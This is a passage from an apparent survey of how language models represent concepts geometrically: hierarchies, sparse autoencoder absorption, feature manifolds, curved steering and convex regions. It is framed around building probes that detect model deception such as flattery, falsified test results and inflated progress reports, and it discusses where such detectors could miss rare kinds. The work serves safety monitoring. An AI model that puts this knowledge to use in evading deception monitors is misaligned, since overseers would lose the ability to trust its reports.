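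The most direct test of the theory is the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. This cosine was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that this is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, where even unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. Park, the theory's lead author, replied on the forum LessWrong with two new comparisons.

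In one comparison, replacing each parent with a random category moved the cosine far from zero. This is expected because subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a difference that points partly away from that vector. A cosine near zero therefore means the child contains about one full copy of its parent, which does not happen by chance.

The other comparison had a problem, because every bird word is also an animal word and so the same words went into both estimates. Park found that this overlap produces perpendicular vectors even for meaningless categories, such as {dog, sandwich, running} inside {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. The researchers therefore drew a separate sample of words for each category. The real categories stayed perpendicular, while the cosine for the meaningless ones fell to around −0.2. This is decent evidence that meaning contributes to the geometry,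 though the gap is much smaller than the one for random parents.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports similar shapes for languages. Three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly perpendicular to the direction for their family, such as Germanic. Only the right angle is informative, because any three points that are not on a line form a triangle. Similar languages also lie closer together, and a family tree alone does not capture these degrees of similarity.

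### A hierarchy from word statistics

Park and colleagues derive their geometry from what a concept vector should do, while Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar one from how often words appear near each other. They found that words close together in WordNet co-occur more often than chance, and that this excess shrinks roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet. Word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" analogies, learns its vectors from such statistics, so co-occurrence determines the geometry of those vectors.

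Nava and Wyart's simplest example has seven words. "Organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" are at the bottom. They looked for the directions along which the seven words' vectors vary most. All seven words have the same sign along the direction of greatest variation, so it reveals little about the branches. The next direction separates the animal branch from the plant branch, and later ones separate bird from fish and flower from tree.

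With Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, the variance is about 2.7 for animals against plants and 1.8 for bird against fish. The broad contrast has more variance because six words contribute to it, and words in the same branch reinforce one another. Nava and Wyart prove that broader splits have more variance than finer ones in any regular two-way tree if the excess co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. They then sampled up to 5,000 fifteen-word trees for each starting word. The vectors from both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predicted directions much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels did.

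The two accounts differ on how exact the right angles are and why they appear. Park and colleagues treat exact right angles as the ideal, which training only approximates. Nava and Wyart applied the same cosine test to vectors built only from their fitted curve and found that, even without noise, the differences were close to perpendicular to the parent but not exactly so. Gemma's angles are only close to 90 degrees, so they fit both accounts.

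The word2vec result is more informative because, if simple word statistics are enough to produce this geometry, finding it in Gemma is not evidence that the model has special machinery for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their theory covers fixed word vectors and leaves out ambiguous words, so it does not yet explain how a language model represents a concept in context.

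### How a flat dictionary distorts a hierarchy

A standard SAE doesn't record that one latent belongs under another. When its dictionary grows, several narrow latents may replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This split does little harm, since the two latents can be combined to find all the words that start with L.

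Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model stores a feature for "starts with S" along a direction s, and a feature for the word "short" along a perpendicular direction h. The activation for "short" is s + h. A person would want two latents to be active, one for each feature.

Training can lower the total strength by tilting the atom of the "short" latent towards s. This latent then supplies part of "starts with S", so the other latent has less to contribute. Once the tilted atom points along s + h, the "short" latent rebuilds the whole activation alone. The encoder then learns to switch off the "starts with S" latent whenever the word is "short", so reconstruction is still perfect but the general latent fails to fire on a word that starts with S.

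Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. One of them, the parent, was present on 25% of inputs. Another, its child, was present on 5%, and only when the parent was. For these two features, 100 typical inputs need the following number of active latents:

| Features present | Inputs | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
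|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Parent and child | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 25 |

Absorption saves five activations without reducing accuracy. It also lowers the total strength, which SAEs are usually penalized for, from 30 to about 27 if each feature has strength one. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorbed the parent when they did not. Absorption can therefore occur even where the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, since every feature in this experiment was a direction and few were active at once.

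The same thing happens in real models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's atom pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the first latent's atom did, but the latent activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. The effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its atom.

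They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where the general latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed part.

### Hierarchies as sets

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples. In their account, one concept is a child of another if every example of the child is also an example of the parent. Ideally, the inputs that activate the child's latent are then a subset of those that activate the parent's. Splitting replaces one broad set of activating inputs with several narrow sets that hardly overlap. In absorption, the parent's latent does not activate on some of the child's examples.

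They checked 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B using word beginnings, since every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each beginning, they chose the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of its words. Only 0.8% of 58,104 parent–child pairs had one latent's set properly inside the other's. In 39% of pairs, the parent and child had the same set, and in another 29% neither set contained the other.

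This also complicates the usual explanation of absorption. Almost none of the latents that took over the words a letter's latent missed were children of that latent, and about half of the inputs that activated them did not start with that letter. One responded to "st" anywhere near the start of a word, including in "estanding". Ordinary categories were also split, with latents for the days of the week often lying outside the set for "time". A dictionary can therefore have a hierarchy that differs from the human one.

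Allowing more latents to be active closes the holes. As Zhang and colleagues raised the number allowed, the chance that a parent latent was active when its child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91, and then to 0.99. But by the last stage, the latents were responding to several unrelated things.

### When children collapse into their parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean that several children collapse into a single latent for the parent, losing the differences between them. This is nearly the reverse of how Chanin and colleagues use the term, which is for cases where the parent latent doesn't activate because a child latent represents the parent concept in its place.

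The theory uses a simple recipe for generating activations. There is a parent direction v of length one, and each child has its own direction r, also of length one and perpendicular to all the others. The vector for a child is v + αr, where α sets how much the children differ. If k children are present together, the activation is k times v plus α times the sum of their own directions. A dictionary pays for its squared error, plus λ for each active latent. It has two simple options:

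- **One latent per child:** there is no error, so the cost is λk.
- **One latent for the parent:** the children's own directions are missing, which adds an error of α²k, so the cost is α²k + λ.

The parent is cheaper once λ exceeds

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Suppose a text mentions three fruits and α is 0.5. The boundary is at λ = 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.5, three separate latents give a loss of 1.5 and a single "fruit" latent gives 1.25, so dropping the information about which fruits they are lowers the loss. At λ = 0.3, the losses are 0.9 and 1.05, so the separate latents are better. If only one fruit is present, collapsing never lowers the loss, because the dictionary uses one latent either way and the parent adds an error. "Short" is such a case, so the formula does not predict when absorption in Chanin's sense will occur.

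Trained SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 artificial settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent as well as latents for the children's own directions, an option the formula leaves out.

The researchers then studied families of WordNet nouns in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They estimated a boundary for each family and measured how much better the dictionary's atoms matched the family's shared direction than the children's directions. Families with a low boundary should collapse more easily, so the boundary and this measure should be negatively correlated. In families not used to design the measure, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. None of 500 random regroupings of the children produced a correlation as strong.

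These effects are large, but they come from a measure that the researchers developed after their original one failed. The original measure, which they had committed to in advance, was how often members of a family shared the same strongest latent. It gave a correlation of +0.41, where they had required −0.6 or lower, and it mostly reflected family size. The new measure had a different version for each layer, and the researchers fixed both versions before looking at the held-out families. Steering gives less support because pushing along a parent's direction or a child's direction raised the parent category's score by the same amount. *HiPACE* therefore does not show that the parent has a separate role in the model.

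### Dictionaries designed for hierarchies

Bussmann and colleagues (2025) designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. Its latents form nested groups, and training requires each group to rebuild the activation by itself. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is only in a larger one, "starts with S" must still fire on the word "short", because the smallest group has to rebuild the activation without the "short" latent. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this SAE recovered parent and child features without absorption.

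*HiPACE* predicts a different effect for Matryoshka SAEs. Once the smallest group contains the parent, activating a latent for a child's own direction lowers the loss only if λ is below α². In the fruit example, this threshold drops from 0.375 to 0.25, so details about individual fruits are lost at a lower λ. A Matryoshka SAE could therefore reduce absorption in Chanin's sense but increase it in the *HiPACE* sense.

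Costa and colleagues (2025) based their SAE on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. For the earlier "bird" vector, (3, 0, 2, 0), it could first pick "animal" and subtract (3, 0, 0, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 2, 0), is what distinguishes a bird from other animals. The method suits a geometry in which each refinement is perpendicular to its parent. Costa and colleagues also applied it to a vision-language model, where it found structure that images and text share, although the two had seemed to occupy separate parts of the space.

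*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on the language model GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 24,000 latents. The matching-pursuit SAE rebuilt activations most accurately, but it did worse than a standard SAE on splitting and absorption, and its latents were harder to interpret. The Matryoshka SAE did much better than the standard one on both problems. An encoder that fits the theoretical geometry therefore does not seem to guarantee latents that match human categories.

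Cao and colleagues also criticize how researchers identify parents and children in a dictionary. Under the usual rule, one latent is another's parent if it is active nearly every time the other is. A latent that is active very often will therefore count as a parent of almost any other latent. One latent they studied was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it qualified as the parent of many unrelated latents.

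Rarer latents can be false parents too. One responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children included a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was always active on those words, but only very weakly.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. They train a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept and check that both the parent's atom and the child's atom point along it. The political latent fails this check because the atom for time contributes almost nothing to the direction for political words.

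The Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning each latent a parent and keeping it inactive unless that parent is active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the general levels must reconstruct the activation without using the more specific ones. Training also periodically moves unused children to parents that need more of them.

The Tree SAE had many more parent–child pairs that met both requirements than the other designs did. It roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and rebuilt activations more accurately. Part of its advantage in finding pairs comes from its design, since a child in the tree cannot be active without its parent. The design does not guarantee that pairs meet the requirement about atoms, and some failed it. The rigid tree also left many latents unused.

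A tree also allows each latent only one parent, but many concepts have several. For example, a second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Does deception have a common core?

All animals share an obvious property, as do all fruits and all words that start with S, but the different kinds of deception or harm may not. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single property, only a network of overlapping similarities. Harm, which researchers have divided into as many as 55 sub-concepts, could be such a category. Poisoning and slander, for example, may have little in common except that people object to both.

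If deception is a parent concept in Park and colleagues' sense, every kind of deception contains the same component in about the same amount. Steering along that component should make deception more likely without favoring flattery over false reports. If the kinds of deception share no such component, a vector estimated from some of them should generalize poorly to the rest, as in the shuffled word sets.

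To test this, the developer would have to hold whole kinds of deception out of training, not just random examples. A probe trained on every kind could combine a separate direction for each, and would then do well on new examples of those kinds even if the kinds had nothing in common. Success on a kind absent from training would be much better evidence of a shared component.

The WordNet experiments cannot settle the matter, because they classify single words by meaning. The word "lie" has a place in the hierarchy of verbs, but whether a model is lying depends on a whole statement and on what the model believes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) goes beyond single words by learning a linear map from a child concept's activation at one layer to its parent's activation at a later layer. The map can place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", but this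 still classifies a named thing, not the model's own conduct.

Nava and Wyart's theory gives some reason to doubt that different kinds of deception share a strong component. In their theory, "animal" emerges as a broad contrast because words for different animals appear in the same passages. Writers probably mention flattery and falsified test results together much less often, though both are deception. A model could still learn what the two have in common if that helped it predict text, for instance because people react to both with distrust.

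## The view that concepts are curved surfaces

A hierarchy sorts cases into kinds, but many properties vary by degree. Temperature runs from freezing to scorching, and a misleading statement can range from a tactful omission to a complete fabrication. On the curved-surface view, a model stores each value of such a property as a point on a manifold, with similar values close together. If deception works this way, the developer would need a group of latents to tell how deceptive a statement is.

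### Circles, helices and curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Location might fail this test, because latitude and longitude can vary independently, and so might a set of separate directions for dog breeds. To find candidates, they took dictionaries for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped atoms that pointed in similar directions. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. In others, so did the months and, in GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century.

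They then checked whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. In the early layers, they moved an activation from one day's point on the circle to another's and set everything else in the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for calendar arithmetic.

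In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models store numbers on a related shape, a generalized helix, which combines a line with several circles. As a number grows, its point moves steadily along the line and repeatedly around the circles, much as the last digit repeats every ten. The models add two numbers by combining angles, like adding hours on a clock face. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is more accurate than adding lengths along the line, which are noisy.

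Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives whole tokens rather than individual characters. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A single direction doesn't capture this curve, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Ten latents cover the curve. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

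Replacing the part of the activation in those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, but placing them all along a single straight line would make neighboring counts hard to tell apart.

Names such as "helix" are approximate. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to a model's character counts and got an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 when the range went up to 300. Removing the helix from the activations had little effect on line breaks within the shorter range.

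Image models have similar families of latents. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that detect curved edges. Each responds most strongly to one orientation and less as the edge turns away from it. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton trained SAEs on the model's early layers and found curve detectors missing from the known family of neurons.

### Features as values with distances

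*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of possible values with a distance between every two of them. The feature "is in Arabic" has only one value. Kinds of animal are separate values, and the distance between two of them is the number of steps through the family tree. Dates form a loop, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. The definition covers the single directions of the sum view and hierarchies as well as curves.

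Modell and colleagues then make two assumptions. The first is that values and their representations match one to one, without jumps, so a loop of values produces a loop of activations. The second is that for nearby values, the cosine between two representations depends only on the distance between the values. From these they prove that the distance between values is proportional to distance measured along the manifold, though not necessarily to the straight-line distance between representations.

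Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's representation of the years from 1900 to 1999. The order along the curve was almost perfect, but the distances did not match the number of years between dates, because recent years were more spread out. The researchers then measured the distance between dates using log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. A model may plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but the researchers chose this scale after a simpler one had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

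Modell and colleagues also explain why bending could be useful. The next layer starts with weighted sums, which can only rise or fall steadily along a straight line, so it could not detect "extreme temperature" in the earlier example. Suppose instead that the model stores a temperature t, scaled from −1 to 1, as the point (t, t²). The second number is large at both extremes and small in between, so a single threshold on it detects extreme temperatures.

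### Why text statistics produce curves

Curves can also appear without being useful. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often pairs of months appear near each other in Wikipedia. The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the months, so January and March behave much like June and August. They proved that a method such as word2vec, which learns from these counts, must then give a month at angle θ on the calendar a vector of this form:

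(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

Because the sizes a₁, a₂ and so on get smaller, the first two numbers trace a large circle and the later ones add ripples to it. A sequence that does not wrap around, such as historical years, gives an open curve with ripples. Both predictions closely matched word vectors and the activations of a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle. Their order can be recovered from the many other words that are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" and "beach" more often with "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from circles to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

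Finding such a shape in a language model therefore does not show that the model needs it, and the same is true of Nava and Wyart's hierarchies. These proofs also cover only fixed word vectors, so they do not explain how a language model uses context to distinguish the month of May from the verb "may".

### Adding manifolds together

An activation usually represents several things at once. Bhalla and colleagues therefore describe it as an additive mixture of manifolds:

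x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k

Each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. For a headline about a heatwave at Wimbledon on Sunday, the activation would be a point on the temperature curve, plus a point on the circle of days, plus some amount of "tennis". The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points that can be made by adding one point from each.

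The sum view is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a straight line that starts at zero and runs in one direction. A point on a ray is a strength times an atom, so the formula becomes x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a precise setting for their mathematics and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

### A circle worked by hand

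Take a circle of radius one, on which the value at angle θ is the point (cos θ, sin θ). If strengths can be negative, the two atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough, with strengths cos θ and sin θ. But the strengths in a standard SAE cannot be negative, so these atoms reach only the quarter of the circle between them. Covering all of it takes at least three atoms, such as the three at 120 degrees in the earlier hand-worked example. (An SAE could manage with two if its constant offset moved the starting point to (−1, −1), but both latents would then be active on almost every input, including those that mention no day.)

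Three atoms are enough to rebuild the circle perfectly, but more atoms can do it with less total strength. With n evenly spaced atoms, the point halfway between two neighbors needs a total strength of 1/cos(180°/n). That is 2 for three atoms (one unit of each neighbor), 1.41 for four, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. SAE training often penalizes total strength, so adding atoms beyond three can keep lowering the loss.

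If only one latent may be active at a time, seven atoms, one for each day, fit seven separate days exactly. If the property varies continuously, the worst case is a point halfway between two atoms, at an angle of π/7 (about 26 degrees) from each, where the smallest possible error is sin(π/7), or about 0.43. Averaged around the circle, however, the squared error is only about 6% of the variance. A dictionary that treated a continuous circle as seven separate things would still have a reconstruction score of about 94%, so a high score does not show whether the property is continuous or discrete.

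### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and the dictionary uses the same group for every point on it.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch, and latents for different stretches are hardly ever active together. The seven one-at-a-time atoms are an example.
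- **Dilution:** several latents are active on every stretch, their ranges overlap, and the whole group is much larger than the manifold requires.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. In both, the geometry is still there, but no single latent shows it.

They prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional space spanned by k of the dictionary's atoms. If every pair of atoms in the dictionary overlaps by less than 1/(2k − 1), and the dictionary rebuilds the manifold accurately, then those k atoms alone rebuild it almost as accurately.

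The theorem assumes an ideal search for the best code, with negative strengths allowed. For a circle, k is 2 and atoms must overlap by less than 1/3. A non-negative code needs a third atom in the same plane, and three atoms in a plane always include a pair that overlaps by at least 1/2. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a standard SAE can capture even a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, for a total of 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, and every data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

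Small groups of latents rebuilt the shapes best when about four latents could be active. That allows about one latent for each shape present, which is too few to rebuild a sphere, so even the best setting was a compromise that fell short of complete capture. Allowing more active latents led to dilution.

The main experiment used activations from layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts varied one property at a time, including colors, temperatures, ages, days, years and the formality of a text. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, including the standard and Matryoshka designs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. For each property, they picked latents one by one and measured how well the chosen ones reconstructed the manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which places the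 SAEs in the dilution regime. Requiring non-negative strengths raises the minimum number of latents by only one, so it does not explain why so many were useful.

As the year in a prompt changed, the strength of each latent rose and fell smoothly, like the activity of a brain cell that responds most strongly to certain values. Some latents responded to the last digit, so their pattern repeated every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. A year such as 1987 could then be a sum of "ends in 7" and "1980s". Someone who looked only at the latent for "ends in 7" would have no reason to connect it with a timeline.

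### What tiling costs

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worry that a dictionary could spend its latents on tiling common manifolds and never learn rare features. If feature i appears on a share pᵢ of inputs and nᵢ latents cover it, the average loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where each L says how much loss remains with that many latents. For a feature that is either present or absent, one latent does everything possible. For a manifold, each additional latent may help a little, as on the circle.

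Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manifold appears on 10% of inputs and that adding one more latent to tile it lowers the loss on those inputs by 0.001. The average loss over all inputs then falls by 0.0001. A latent for a rare kind of deception that appears on one input in 100,000 can lower the average loss by at most about 0.00001, a tenth as much, so training favors the extra tile.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that n latents reduce a manifold's loss to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, most new latents eventually go to the manifold. In one simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

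They leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem. When they trained SAEs on circles and spheres whose radius also varied, extra latents soon stopped improving the SAEs, and the SAEs did not tile the surfaces. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of their calendar circles varies with what they call intensity, so real manifolds may be harmless in the same way. The developer still cannot assume that a very large dictionary contains a latent for every rare kind of deception.

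### Finding the latents that belong together

If a manifold is spread over many latents, the developer needs a way to find those latents. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that atoms can belong together without being similar. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane of a circle but are perpendicular. They look instead at which latents are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

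Write s = 1 for an active latent and s = −1 for an inactive one. The model makes the probability of a whole pattern of activity proportional to

exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active overall. Once the model has accounted for all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives positive couplings within a group. Shattering gives negative ones because, for example, a latent for Monday is off when a latent for Tuesday is on. Dilution gives a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign.

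They compared five measures on the top three latents for each of colors, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the chance that one latent is active when another is, separated the three properties most clearly. The similarity of atoms did not separate them. This test used only nine latents, but the method also worked on a whole SAE, where it recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how much error or imprecision a scientific text attributes to its measurements (epistemic uncertainty).

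Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround, because overlapping latents blur the pattern of couplings. Goodfire, the company where many of them work, has since built dictionaries whose basic unit is a block of several directions. These dictionaries limit how many blocks are active, rather than how many latents, so a whole circle can count as one item.

### Steering along a curve

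Suppose a researcher wants to move an activation from Monday to Thursday. Ordinary steering follows the straight line between the two points. On a circle of radius one, the midpoint of this line is 0.22 from the center, where the differences between days almost vanish. Steering along the curve keeps the activation on the circle and moves it through Tuesday and Wednesday.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering in a straight line, using questions about days, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Steering along this curve moved the model's answers through the neighboring values in order. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between distant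 values, which the researchers call "teleportation", and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day or month.

They also measured how far the model's answers deviated from the probability patterns it produces without steering. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Over the four tasks, it was 2.8 times as large on average with straight steering. The results were similar in a small model that predicts video of a car climbing a hill. Straight steering produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the slope.

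Steering in a straight line can also produce the right average but the wrong spread. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports this for a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve centered on 300. Steering it in a straight line until the center reached 500 made the predictions far too spread out, while steering along the manifold kept the spread about right.

The difference between straight and curved steering matters only where the manifold bends. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of a curved method grew with the curvature on artificial manifolds whose curvature could be adjusted. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers a model between personas, found that straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the surface is flat. The success of straight steering for refusal is therefore compatible with this view if the relevant part of the manifold is nearly flat.

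### Curves or separate points?

Researchers can draw a smooth curve through the averages for the seven days of the week whether or not the model uses the space between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether anything lies between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, close to the output, and had seen gradual changes. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the model's behavior barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next, which suggests seven separate states.

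Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" move a day's activation slightly towards the previous or next day, as if its position on the circle also represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

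When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the center of the circle along the spoke for one of the days, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. Activations from tens of thousands of web page excerpts formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

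The best-known circle in a language model therefore looks more like the seven one-at-a-time atoms of the hand-worked example than like a continuous curve. It is still a circle in that neighboring days have similar representations, which they would not have if the atoms were nearly perpendicular. Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to weekdays and caution that researchers do not fully understand what a model's sensitivity to small pushes reveals. Weekdays are separate things to begin with, whereas colors and temperatures have values in between, so we should not expect the same result for them.

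Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and treat the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption that real representations may not satisfy.

### Were the examples chosen to fit?

Most of the clear examples are ordered quantities that researchers chose in advance. If the prompts differ only in one number, the activations depend only on that number, so researchers are almost certain to find some kind of curve. It is more informative that neighboring values lie close together and that moving the activations along the curve changes the model's output in the right order.

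Concepts without an obvious scale are harder to study this way. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, found few interpretable multidimensional features, and did not know why. Modell and colleagues have to guess how far apart a concept's values are before they can test the guess, and they say guessing would be difficult for emotions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with any concept that nobody knows how to express as a number. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that earlier methods of steering along a curve need labelled averages and a decision about whether the values form a line or a loop. Their own method needs neither, but its main test was again a set of four arithmetic tasks.

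There are exceptions. The group for epistemic uncertainty came from an unsupervised search, and personas are a social concept with no natural order. Goodfire also reports that a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease appeared as a clean curve in a model of epigenetic data. These cases make it unlikely that curves result only from how researchers choose their prompts, but they do not show that most concepts are curved.

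### Deception as a matter of degree

Deception could vary in several ways: how far a statement is from the truth, how sure the model is that it is false, or how much the model leaves out. These are different quantities, since a white lie can be completely false and a misleading report can contain only true sentences. Deception might therefore be a surface with several dimensions, or a combination of several largely unrelated curves.

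Political bias and epistemic uncertainty are the closest examples so far, since both are matters of degree that people have to judge from a text. But Bhalla and colleagues knew about the political bias manifold before their search recovered it. The uncertainty manifold concerns imprecision in scientific measurements, not a model's doubt about its own statement. Neither concept requires the model to compare what it says with what it believes.

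The developer could test the idea with versions of one progress report that range from accurate to slightly rounded up to invented. If deception is a continuous manifold, the activations should line up in that order, those from ordinary conversations should fill the space between the extremes, and steering to the middle in an early layer should produce a moderately misleading report. If the activations form separate clusters instead, as the weekdays do, one latent for each kind of report could be enough. If they lie along a straight line, deception would be a single direction, as in the simplest version of the sum view.

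## The view that concepts are bounded regions

The weighted sum for "bird" can keep rising even when an activation is far beyond that of any real bird. On the region view, a concept covers only the space around its typical cases. The developer's alarm would therefore have to measure how close an activation is to typical cases of deception.

### Convex regions in human concepts

The idea comes from the study of human thinking. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a theory of conceptual spaces, in which each object is a point and similar objects lie close together. The space consists of domains such as color, shape and taste. A property such as "red" is a region of one domain, and the theory predicts that this region is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disk is convex, but a ring isn't, because a line between opposite sides crosses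 the hole. If two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too.

Most concepts involve several domains. In an example from *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), "apple" combines regions for red, round and sweet. The concept also includes weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the domains vary together.

One explanation of why the regions might be convex is that people remember a typical example of each category, its prototype, and assign every new object to the category with the nearest prototype. The points closer to one prototype than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary, and each such side is convex. A category is the overlap of several of these sides, so it is convex too, because any overlap of convex regions is convex.

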